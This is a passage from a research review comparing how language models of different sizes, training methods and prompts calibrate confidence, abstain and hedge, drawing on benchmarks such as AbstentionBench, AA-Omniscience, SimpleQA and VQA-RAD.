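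The shift b matters for very overconfident models. Temperature scaling, a simpler method, only divides the logit by a constant. It can lower a confidence of 95% to near 50% but never below it, so it cannot calibrate a model that is always more than 50% confident but right less than half the time. In Shen's tests, Gemma3-1B got 25.5% of the science questions right. Temperature scaling reduced its ECE from 0.687 to 0.262, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030.

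The fall in average ECE from 0.243 to 0.038 mentioned earlier is for the stated confidence of the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on closed questions from all three datasets. Byun and colleagues found that the average fell from 0.419 to 0.042 on open questions, and from 0.263 to 0.037 on the closed questions of VQA-RAD alone. They fitted the curve on part of the data and tested it on the rest, in five rounds.

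The version of ECE with equal-sized groups improved less on VQA-RAD, from 0.280 to 0.201, and much of the remaining error may be noise. If each of the five test portions held about 50 closed questions and the researchers divided them into ten groups, each group had only five answers. Accuracy in groups of five varies so much by chance that a perfectly calibrated model with 75% accuracy would still have an error of about 0.16 by this measure, so VQA-RAD is too small to show fine differences in calibration.

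### Why discrimination does not improve

Platt scaling leaves the AUROC unchanged because it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence. This holds whenever the slope a is positive, as it was in every case Shen fitted. In the worked example, the AUROC stays at 0.62.

The same reasoning applies to a system that withholds answers below a confidence threshold. Every threshold on the corrected scale withholds exactly the same answers as some threshold on the original scale. Platt scaling can adjust the scores so that answers given 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time, but it doesn't change the error rate for any given share of questions answered.

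Improving the order requires new information. Byun and colleagues slightly altered the image and added a score for how the model's answers changed, as a sign that an answer may not be based on what the image shows. This raised the AUROC by 5.3 percentage points on average and by 7.3 on open questions, but the gains on closed questions were inconsistent.

Larger models are not reliably better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, either. On the closed questions of VQA-RAD, the AUROC for repeated answers went from 0.560 to 0.537 to 0.551 in Qwen3-VL as size increased, from 0.687 to 0.616 to 0.666 in InternVL3, and from 0.618 to 0.625 in LLaVA-NeXT. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) tested five text model configurations on three datasets and found that accuracy rose with size, but confidence ranked the answers about equally well.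 The most accurate model did not have the best ranking on any of the datasets. The results for Qwen3 on MMLU-Pro favour larger models more, though most of the improvement in stated confidence came below 8 billion parameters.

Weak discrimination limits how safely a small model can decide which questions to pass to a person. Shen tested this by looking for a confidence threshold above which a model's error rate would stay below 20%. The test used 200 questions with known answers and required a statistical guarantee, so a low observed error rate was not enough. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and test passed:

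| Model and test | Share of questions answered | Error rate on those answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, science questions | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, science questions | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

In the other 19 cases, the procedure would send every question to a person. The larger Qwen models passed mainly because they were more accurate. On the science questions, the 14B model hardly needed a threshold because it was right 91.8% of the time. Gemma3-12B was nearly as accurate, at 89.2%, but its AUROC was only 0.509, so its stated confidence was almost useless for finding its errors.

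No combination passed when the limit was 10%, partly because there were few calibration questions. A model that makes 16 errors on 200 questions has an observed error rate of 8%, but its true rate could be as high as about 12% at 95% confidence. Correcting for having tried several thresholds would raise that upper bound further.

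## How abstention and hedged wording change with size

A model that knows more has less reason to abstain, so a larger model can abstain less often without being any less cautious. Suppose that two models each receive the same 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 50 | 30 | 20 |

B abstained twice as often as A. But of the questions each model did not answer correctly, A abstained on 10 of 20 (50%) and B on 20 of 50 (40%), so A is slightly more cautious by this measure.

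Two standard measures make the comparison more exact. Abstention recall is the share of the questions calling for abstention on which a model does abstain. Abstention precision is the share of its abstentions that fall on such questions:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{justified abstentions}}{\text{questions that call for abstention}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{justified abstentions}}{\text{all abstentions}}.$$

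If a question has a known answer, an abstention is justified when the model would otherwise have got it wrong. The figures of 50% and 40% are therefore the two models' recall only if all their abstentions were justified. Suppose A would have answered four of its ten abstained questions correctly. Then abstention was justified on only 16 questions, and A abstained on six of them, so its recall is 37.5%, below B's 40%. Its precision is 60%, and abstaining lowers its accuracy by four percentage points, as much as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini on VQA-RAD.

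Abstention rates alone cannot distinguish these two cases. A second run is needed, in which the model must answer the questions it declined. *JMed48k* reports such a run for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini.

### Questions without a definite answer

Another solution is to use questions that no model can answer properly, however much it knows. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 such questions. Some rest on a false premise, some ask about something nobody knows, and others leave out a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight when the question asks for its dose at "5mg/kg". The datasets also contain answerable questions, which show whether a model abstains too readily.

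Average abstention recall hardly changed across Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, a fifty-fold range in size. Among models from different developers, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-4o had the highest averages. Recall was close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing patient information.

An average over 20 datasets can hide opposite effects. On mathematics problems with missing information, models that answered more accurately also tended to abstain more often when they should, but on questions about recent events, the more accurate models abstained less. The scoring is also somewhat noisy, because a small language model judged whether each reply was an abstention and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

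Training for extended reasoning had a clearer effect on abstention than size did. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from. Abstention recall fell by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science questions, where reasoning training usually helps. When the two models reasoned more before answering, their accuracy rose, but their recall stayed level or fell. A comparison between a large reasoning model and a small chat model could therefore show a difference in abstention that has nothing to do with size.

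### Abstention when the model sees images

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, found a larger role for size. They concluded that larger models abstain better within a family, but that size does not predict abstention across families. They studied embodied question answering, in which a robot answers questions about its surroundings from its camera recordings. Their test pairs 1,636 answerable questions with 1,636 that call for abstention, such as "What is on the white cabinet?" in a home with several white cabinets.

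Their detailed results for Qwen3-VL only partly support the first conclusion. The table shows how often each size abstained, for the standard version and a "thinking" version that reasons before it answers. The rates on answerable questions are calculated from the published recall and precision.

| Size | Standard, should abstain | Standard, answerable | Thinking, should abstain | Thinking, answerable |
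|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 23.6% | 11.9% | 25.6% | 8.6% |
| 4B | 27.9% | 6.7% | 27.1% | 6.1% |
| 8B | 33.9% | 7.5% | 27.0% | 5.3% |
| 32B | 31.3% | 4.5% | 21.7% | 2.0% |

In the standard version, recall rose up to 8 billion parameters and then dipped by less than the margin of error, which was about three points. In the thinking version, recall stayed nearly level and then fell five points at the largest size.

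Abstention rates on answerable questions matter more for the VQA-RAD result, because models lose correct answers only by abstaining on those questions. These abstentions became rarer with size in both versions, apart from a small rise between the standard 4B and 8B models. The 32B models also distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions better. If abstentions on unanswerable questions count as hits and those on answerable questions as false alarms, the standard version's d′ rose from 0.46 at 2B to 1.21 at 32B.

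Differences between families were much larger. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a recall of 42.8%, GPT-4o 32.1%, Qwen3-VL-4B 27.3%, GPT-5 22.2% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 1.0%. People reached 91.2%. When abstaining was correct, GPT-5 did so less often than Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model. The images show rooms rather than X-rays, but the result does not suggest that GPT-5 is generally reluctant to answer questions about images.

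### Medical questions with an option to abstain

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Knowing When to Abstain* that larger models were little better than smaller ones at abstaining on multiple-choice medical questions. They tested models from several families on MedQA, a set of licensing exam questions, and on clinical questions from AMBOSS, a medical learning platform. They added an abstain option to the questions and made a harder version of each by removing the fact that mattered most for the answer.

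Model size had an irregular effect in two Qwen families tested on 700 AMBOSS questions. The prompt asked the models to reason step by step and gave no worked examples.

| Model | Accuracy, no abstain option | Accuracy, with option | Abstained | Abstained, key fact removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 18.4% | 15.9% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 26.4% | 26.3% | 10.1% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.7% | 28.9% | 23.1% | 27.9% |
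| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.9% | 24.9% | 56.4% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 47.7% | 43.1% | 14.9% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 23.1% | 13.3% | 39.3% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.6% | 26.4% | 14.9% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.1% | 40.0% | 6.9% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.0% | 46.3% | 6.4% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.6% | 28.7% | 24.0% | 33.7% |

In Qwen2.5, the 7B model abstained most often. In Qwen3, the smallest model abstained most often, and the abstention rate fell as model size increased to 8B, then rose at 14B.

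The table also shows a size reversal caused by abstention. Without the abstain option, Qwen2.5-7B beat the 3B model by nine points. With the option, the 7B model abstained on more than half of the questions and scored four points lower than the 3B model. With 700 questions, the four-point gap could be chance, but the 7B model's own 21-point drop could not. So a larger model can score lower than a smaller one because it is more cautious, at least when it has an explicit way to abstain.

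This is the best example of the effect that Wang and colleagues proposed for GPT-5, but it does not show that size causes such caution. The 14B model abstained on only 15% of the questions and scored highest in its family. With four worked examples in the prompt, the 7B model's abstention rate fell to 17.4%, and its score was again higher than the 3B model's, at 40.1% to 30.3%. Wang and colleagues did not report giving GPT-5 an option to abstain.

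The four OpenAI models in the study (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini) had a reported abstention rate of zero on AMBOSS under every condition, even when the key fact was missing. The rate was the same for larger and smaller versions, but the researchers may have processed the answers incorrectly. GPT-4.1-nano scored 45.3% when it answered directly but only 21.3%, which is close to guessing, when the prompt asked for reasoning. The researchers read a single answer token, which may not contain the chosen letter if a model begins with its reasoning.

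Machcha and colleagues also found that adding the abstain option usually increased uncertainty and often lowered accuracy a little, though there were exceptions among larger models. They measured uncertainty by conformal prediction, which uses a model's token probabilities to build a set of options that should contain the correct one at least 90% of the time. A larger set means more uncertainty. They reported that GPT-4.1's accuracy and set size sometimes rose together. Their AMBOSS figures for the model show little change in either. Without worked examples, accuracy went from 82.4% to 81.9% and one measure of set size from 5.11 to 5.05.

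Part of the usual increase in set size may come from the longer list of options rather than from greater uncertainty. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4o-mini's average set grew by exactly one option, from 5.71 to 6.71, when the researchers added one option to the list.

The researchers also had people judge 49 of the questions with a missing fact, and these annotators thought abstaining was appropriate for 38 of them. Qwen models abstained on five of those 38 and on two of the other 11, which gives a recall of 13% and a precision of 71%. The precision is based on only seven abstentions, but the low recall fits the other evidence that models answer many questions they should decline.

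### Different sizes within commercial families

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, Nature, 2024) found that larger models avoided fewer questions. The study compared models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition and anagrams. The larger and more heavily tuned models gave more correct answers, but they also gave wrong answers to many questions that earlier models had avoided. In the GPT family, newer models were both larger and more heavily tuned, so the two effects are hard to separate.

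Newer commercial models neither follow nor reverse this pattern consistently. Two tests provide enough detail to compare sizes.

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) asked 36 models 6,000 difficult factual questions about subjects such as law, health and software, and told them to answer only if they were confident. The published "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right. Together with accuracy, it gives the share of all questions answered wrongly. The responses that were neither fully right nor wrong are abstentions and partly correct answers.

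In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) tested models with 3,000 questions about invented people and places, events after the models' training, obscure facts, and values deleted from a document. A model should withhold an answer to most of these questions. Their measure of restraint combines abstentions with hedged answers.

The table gives the rates for both tests, calculated from the published scores. "Withheld" includes partly correct answers in the first test and hedged answers in the second. The last column gives withheld answers as a share of withheld and wrong answers combined, to allow for differences in knowledge.

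| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Withheld, of those not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 51% |
| Jackson and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 74% |
| Şenol and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 5% | 13% | 82% | 87% |
| Şenol and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3% | 11% | 86% | 89% |
| Şenol and colleagues | GPT-4o | 13% | 50% | 38% | 43% |
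| Şenol and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 7% | 65% | 28% | 30% |
| Şenol and colleagues | Amazon Nova Pro | 7% | 49% | 44% | 48% |
| Şenol and colleagues | Amazon Nova Micro | 3% | 53% | 44% | 45% |

Haiku, Anthropic's smaller line of models, withheld more answers than the larger Claude model in both tests. After adjusting for how much each model knows, the difference remains large on the factual questions but nearly disappears on the other test. The Claude models also come from different releases, so changes in training could explain either result. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are more closely matched, and GPT-4o withheld answers ten percentage points more often. The two Nova models withheld almost the same share of answers.

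The developer mattered much more than the size. Claude Haiku 4.5 withheld three times as many answers as GPT-4o-mini, a gap of nearly 59 percentage points, although both are small commercial models. Part of this gap comes from the automatic labelling. Şenol and colleagues checked 560 replies by hand and found that the program had understated restraint by 14 points on average, and by less for Claude than for the other models. The difference in error was about 12 points, too small to account for the whole gap.

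Models from the same family can behave very differently on different tests. Claude models took the top four places for restraint in the test by Şenol and colleagues, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never abstained on the robot questions. Caution on one kind of question is therefore weak evidence of caution on another, and neither test contains radiology images.

Newer models do not generally abstain more than older ones. Claude Sonnet 5 withheld 74% of its answers, compared with 82% for Claude Sonnet 4, and gave more right answers and slightly more wrong ones. GPT-5.4-mini withheld 28.0%, almost the same as the 27.5% for GPT-4o-mini.

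GPT-5 was one of the less cautious large models on the factual questions. Although it was told to answer only if confident, at its high reasoning setting it got 39% right and about 49% wrong, so it declined at most about 12%. Claude Haiku 4.5 probably declined about 58%. The full-size GPT-5 can therefore guess readily when it doesn't know the answer, but Jackson and colleagues did not report separate figures for GPT-5-mini, so we can't tell from this result which of the two OpenAI models abstains more.

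### The newest models

The current version of the same test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dates from October 2026 and leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not directly comparable with the older ones. It ranks models by the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining.

Two of the leading models reach similar net scores in very different ways. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46, so about 22% of its responses are wrong and only 10% are abstentions or partly correct. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and gives wrong answers to only 11% of the questions it does not get right, so about 59% of its responses are right, 5% are wrong and 37% are abstentions or partly correct. A very capable model can therefore abstain often or rarely, depending on how its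 developer built it.

Gemini 4 Argon was even more cautious. Its hallucination rate is 4%, the lowest on the leaderboard, but it is not among the top three by net score. It therefore got at most about 48% of the questions right and must have withheld or only partly answered about half. The names Carbon and Argon do not show which model is larger, so this difference cannot be attributed to size.

On the older set of questions, small models had the lowest hallucination rates. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, the rate was 1% for MiniCPM5-1B, which has one billion parameters. A model that small would know few of the answers to expert questions, so it presumably declined nearly all of them. The next lowest rates were 12% for G9v3-3B and 13% for G9v3-39A5B. If the names follow the usual convention, these models have 3 and 39 billion parameters, so having thirteen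 times as many parameters made almost no difference to the rate.

Small models may have these low rates without recognising the limits of their knowledge. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. Jackson and colleagues pointed out that it would also have a net score of zero, enough for fourth place among their 36 models. The problem would show up in its abstention precision, because it would also decline the questions it could have answered.

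Anthropic also tests its models on 100Q-Hard, a set of hard factual questions. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of results from an Anthropic system card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview got 60.1% right and was unsure about 12.9%, which leaves 27.0% wrong. It was unsure about roughly a third of the questions it did not get right. Claude Opus 4.6 got 41% right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 39.2%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 places the Sonnet class below the Opus and Mythos classes in capability. The accuracy figures follow this ranking, but accuracy alone cannot show whether the two lower-scoring models abstained more or made more errors.

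### Hedged wording

Hedging is harder to compare than abstention because studies often combine the two. Kirichenko and colleagues counted a reply as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty or added caveats instead of giving a definite answer. Their finding that size made almost no difference therefore covers some hedged wording, but it does not show how often each model used phrases such as "possibly" or "cannot be excluded".

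Şenol and colleagues used a program with fixed rules to sort replies into abstentions, hedged answers, and plain answers that were right or wrong. Two people who sorted a sample by hand agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.91 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The program's kappa against the final human labels was only 0.41, and it was particularly poor at recognising hedged answers. Its kappa rose to 0.67 when it only had to separate plain answers from abstentions and hedges combined. The researchers therefore advised against drawing conclusions from the separate counts of abstentions and hedges.

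Neither study provides a reliable count of hedging phrases by model size. The closest evidence comes from Tao and colleagues, who scored the wording of answers and found that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini sounded about equally certain. Their score reflects how certain a whole answer sounds, so a model could still use more hedging words without sounding less certain overall.

A useful count of hedges must account for answer length. If a small model writes one "possibly" in a 20-word answer and a large model writes two in a 100-word answer, the large model hedges twice as often per answer but less than half as often per word. The large model's hedges may also concern side details, while the small model's hedge concerns the diagnosis. Counting only hedges attached to the main finding would avoid both problems, but someone would have to read the answers or check a program's labels against human ones.

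When Kirichenko and colleagues included the models' reasoning text in their scoring, they found more expressions of uncertainty, but the models often still gave a definite final answer. If GPT-5's saved reasoning on VQA-RAD contains more hedges than GPT-5-mini's, that would suggest caution, but it would explain GPT-5's lower score only if the hedged reasoning more often led to the wrong letter.

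## How training, scoring rules and prompts set the willingness to answer

A model answers when its confidence in its best answer exceeds a threshold, and otherwise abstains. It can therefore be cautious because it is unsure or because its threshold is high. Developers can change both its confidence and its threshold through training, and users can change the threshold with a sentence in the prompt, so two models of the same size can differ widely in caution.

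### The confidence threshold

Suppose that a test gives one point for a right answer and none for abstaining, and deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is at least 0 and below 1. If a model has a probability p of being right, its average score from answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}.$$

Answering earns a positive score on average only if the probability of being correct, p, is greater than the threshold t, so a well-calibrated model should answer only when its confidence exceeds t. For t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points. At 70% confidence, answering would earn an average of 0.70 − 0.30 × 3 = −0.20 points, so abstaining, which scores zero, is better. At 80% confidence, it would earn an average of +0.20 points.

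A model can follow this rule exactly and still lose points if it is overconfident. If it is 80% confident but right only 60% of the time, it will answer and lose 0.6 points per question on average.

When wrong answers carry no penalty, t is zero, and any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining. On a yes/no question, even a random guess earns half a point on average. Wang and colleagues scored VQA-RAD without a penalty, so the best strategy was to answer every question.

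### Do accuracy tests teach models to guess?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that general training on text produces some false statements even if the text contains no errors, and that ordinary tests push developers towards models that guess. A person's birthday, for example, follows no pattern, so a model that has hardly seen it can't work it out. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

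Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases. The second part of the argument is that this often fails because developers choose between training methods and model versions using tests that count only right answers. If two models have the same knowledge, the one that guesses when unsure will score higher on these tests than the one that abstains, so developers tend to select for guessing.

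In a later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong marking, however unsure the model is. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little.

The main objection is that the proof shows which strategy scores best, but not that training produces models that follow it. In its blog post about the research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI accepts that tests do not directly cause false answers. It also reports that one of its models abstained on about half of a set of hard factual questions, so developers can evidently train a model to be cautious despite the incentive.

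The argument also applies to models of every size, so it is no reason to expect larger ones to be more cautious. OpenAI suggests that it can be easier for a small model to recognise its limits. For example, a model with no ability in Māori can decline a question in that language, whereas a model with some ability has to estimate whether it has enough to answer.

### When caution reverses a ranking

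OpenAI compared the cautious model in its example, gpt-5-thinking-mini, with the older o4-mini on SimpleQA. On this test, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions and o4-mini on 1%. Their accuracy was similar, at 22% and 24%, but o4-mini answered 75% of the questions wrongly and gpt-5-thinking-mini only 26%.

Kalai and colleagues repeated the comparison and added a run in which the prompt told the models never to abstain. They tested the full-size GPT-5 the same way. The table's figures for GPT-5's right, wrong and missing answers are calculated from its scores with and without a penalty.

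| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right when told never to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 21.8% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 50% |

In the standard run, o4-mini beat GPT-5-mini by 4.6 percentage points. With the instruction never to abstain, GPT-5-mini led by 1.6 points. Both differences are statistically significant because the test has 4,326 questions. Caution can therefore make a model look less knowledgeable than a rival, by a margin about as large as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini on VQA-RAD. GPT-5-mini's abstentions were mostly sensible, since only about 9% of the additional answers were right in the run that forbade abstaining.

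But within the GPT-5 family, the smaller model was far more cautious. Of the questions that each model did not get right, GPT-5-mini left about 75% unanswered and GPT-5 about 14%. Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web*, a page that collects published results, shows a similar pattern. Its figures imply that the full-size thinking model abstained on 5% of all questions, mini on 52% and nano on 58%. These are text questions about facts, so the pattern may differ for X-rays. Still, it is the opposite of what Wang and colleagues proposed, and GPT-5-mini also declined more often than GPT-5 on the Japanese licensing questions.

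### Does confidence drive abstention?

The threshold rule describes what a model should do. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested whether models do something similar without being told to. The research had four phases, all based on SimpleQA questions with four answer options:

1. The models answered 1,000 questions with no option to abstain. The researchers took each model's confidence from its token probabilities, after calibrating them on other questions.
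2. The models answered the same questions again, with abstaining as a fifth option.
3. The researchers changed the internal activity of one model to raise or lower its confidence, and measured how often it abstained.
4. The prompt told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%.

GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right in the first phase. In the second, it abstained on 56.6% of all questions and got 30.0% of all questions right. If its remaining answers stayed the same, about 60% of its abstentions were on questions it had previously answered correctly. The prompt strongly encouraged abstention. It included the line "It's better to be safe than sorry" and a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

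Confidence in the first phase, calculated from token probabilities, predicted these abstentions much better than the difficulty of the question, which the researchers measured by GPT-4o's average accuracy over 20 runs. Confidence alone had a pseudo-R² of 0.106, compared with 0.019 for difficulty, where 0 means no predictive value. Even 0.106 is low, so this measure leaves much of the behaviour unexplained. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer and to abstain at a confidence of about 77%. The confidence that the models stated in words added further predictive power.

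The third phase used activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity while it processes a question. To find the pattern, the researchers subtracted Gemma 3 27B's average activity on 25 low-confidence questions from its average on 25 high-confidence ones. They then added or subtracted this pattern on 500 new questions. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

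With the same parameters, the model would thus have got about 20% of all questions right at one extreme and 50% at the other. Accuracy on the questions it answered changed much less, from 59.2% to 53.7%.

The researchers defined high confidence by the margin between the best answer and the abstain option. This is a weakness because the pattern may partly reflect a preference for or against abstaining, rather than confidence in the answer itself. Their statistical analysis attributed 67% of the effect to a shift in probability from abstaining to the answers, which has the same ambiguity, and 26% to a change in how readily a given level of confidence led to abstention.

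In the fourth phase, GPT-4o abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but was much more cautious than instructed. When its confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a stated threshold of only about 46%. Under the original instruction, Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had to reword the prompt before Gemma abstained often enough to study.

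### Do models follow a stated scoring rule?

Stating the penalty for a wrong answer may not be enough to control a model's caution, because models do not always apply the threshold rule. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on difficult science questions. In the most extreme condition, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so the models should have refused every question, but they refused only 6% to 42%. When there was no penalty, they still refused 1% or 2%.

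The models could do the necessary arithmetic. In the extreme condition, they refused a gamble with the same payoffs, in which one of four boxes held a prize, 93% to 99% of the time. They calculated the expected score in 95 of 100 sampled replies about the gamble, but in only 4 of 100 to the science questions.

Newer models also follow stated rules imperfectly. Kalai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 confidence thresholds for answering of up to 90%. With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% all four scored below the zero they would have received for abstaining on every question.

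*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated the effect of the threshold from that of the wording. The main tests covered 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When the prompt stated a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on an average of 20% of 500 factual questions. Adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average to 91%. But raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with this instruction and by 5.5 points without it, when abstention should have risen or stayed level.

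The models' poor knowledge of their own accuracy cannot be the whole explanation. In a further test, Moon told them how likely their answer was to be correct and asked whether to give it. Their average score was 0.037, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold for answering and 1 means following it exactly.

Moon's results also include larger models, allowing three comparisons between sizes. The table shows abstention rates on the same 500 questions. Where the prompt stated a rule, the threshold was 75%.

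| Model | No rule | Rule only | Rule and "I abstain" line |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 1% | 6% | 94% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 6% | 36% | 98% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12% | 70% | 97% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9% | 67% | 80% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7% | 6% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 17% | 66% |

Qwen3-14B abstained almost three times as often as Qwen3-8B when the prompt contained only the rule, but much less often when it also contained the extra line. One line of the prompt can therefore make the larger Qwen model look more or less cautious than the smaller one. OLMo 2 32B abstained more often than the 7B version under all three prompts, while the larger OLMo 3.1 abstained about as often as OLMo 3 or less often.

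### Prompts that encourage abstention

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tried to make abstention more selective with a prompt that combines a request for the model's confidence, the scoring rule, and principles such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. In the main test, a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost one point and abstaining earned 0.4. At confidence p, answering has an expected score of p − (1 − p), which is greater than 0.4 only when p is above 70%.

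Each time the model abstained, the researchers asked for its best guess to see whether it would have been right. These are the results for GPT-5-mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Prompt | Questions answered | Wrong, of those answered | Right, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97% | 53.3% | 45% |
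| Say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29.0% | 22.0% | 23% |
| I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 36% |

Simply asking the model to say "I don't know" prevented 88% of the errors, but the model gave only 47% of the right answers it could have given, and its ordinary accuracy halved. I-CALM prevented 64% of the errors and kept 81% of the right answers.

Given the same request, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite still answered 70% of the questions, while Llama-3-8B answered only 0.2%. Comparing two models under one such prompt may therefore measure how sensitive they are to its wording more than how cautious they are in general.

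For GPT-5-mini, ranking the answers by stated confidence and keeping the same number of them gave a slightly lower error rate (32.3%) than I-CALM. Averaged over the three models, I-CALM separated right from wrong answers 28.7% better than the strongest alternative at the same abstention rate. Zong and colleagues found that the reward for abstaining had the largest effect of the three elements. This seems to conflict with Moon's tests, where the threshold was also the reward for abstaining and had a weak effect. Moon suggests that the two results are consistent if the presence of a reward for abstaining matters but its size does not.

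### Post-training changes confidence at a fixed size

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains an early example of post-training changing a model's calibration. It plots GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after post-training. The expected calibration error rose from 0.007 to 0.074, although the model's size did not change.

Moon compared two stages of post-training in four open model families. The first stage trains a model on example answers, and the second on pairs of better and worse answers. After the second stage, the overconfidence gap on multiple-choice questions was larger in all four families, by 9.3 percentage points on average, while accuracy hardly changed. A simple rescaling of confidence removed most of the difference, so the second stage had mainly made the probabilities more extreme.

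The method of post-training matters as well. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, started from one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and trained it further on the same mathematics problems in three ways:

- **Supervised training:** the model learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model.
- **Reinforcement learning:** the model wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right.
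- **On-policy distillation:** the model wrote its own solutions, and a larger model's token probabilities served as the target for each step.

The researchers measured confidence by how strongly the model's token probabilities favoured a few continuations. The AUROC in the table measures how well the model's confidence before any reasoning separates the problems it went on to solve from those it failed. The accuracy columns compare a majority vote over all sampled solutions with a vote over the most confident 10%. All figures are averages over four sets of problems.

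| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all solutions | Accuracy, most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The three trained models have the same size and nearly the same accuracy, but their confidence differs greatly. After reinforcement learning, the model tended to be more confident at the start on problems it would fail, but once it had written its solutions, its confidence was the most useful of the three for choosing among them. These figures measure discrimination rather than the level of confidence, so they do not show which method makes a model more cautious, but they imply that the same threshold would lead the three models to abstain on different questions.

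Training can also produce caution that depends on the exact prompt. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to answer or decline according to a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, which was not used in training, it answered only 1% of the questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised that share to more than 93%.

The effect of training for extended reasoning on caution also varies. It reduced abstention in the models that Kirichenko and colleagues compared, but OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini abstained more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The later reasoning model o4-mini almost never abstained on SimpleQA, but GPT-5-mini abstained on more than half of the questions.

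### Why comparing released models does not isolate size

Released models of different sizes often differ in post-training too. MedGemma 27B, for example, trained on two datasets that the 4B version did not use. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini differently, so any difference in caution between them might not come from size.

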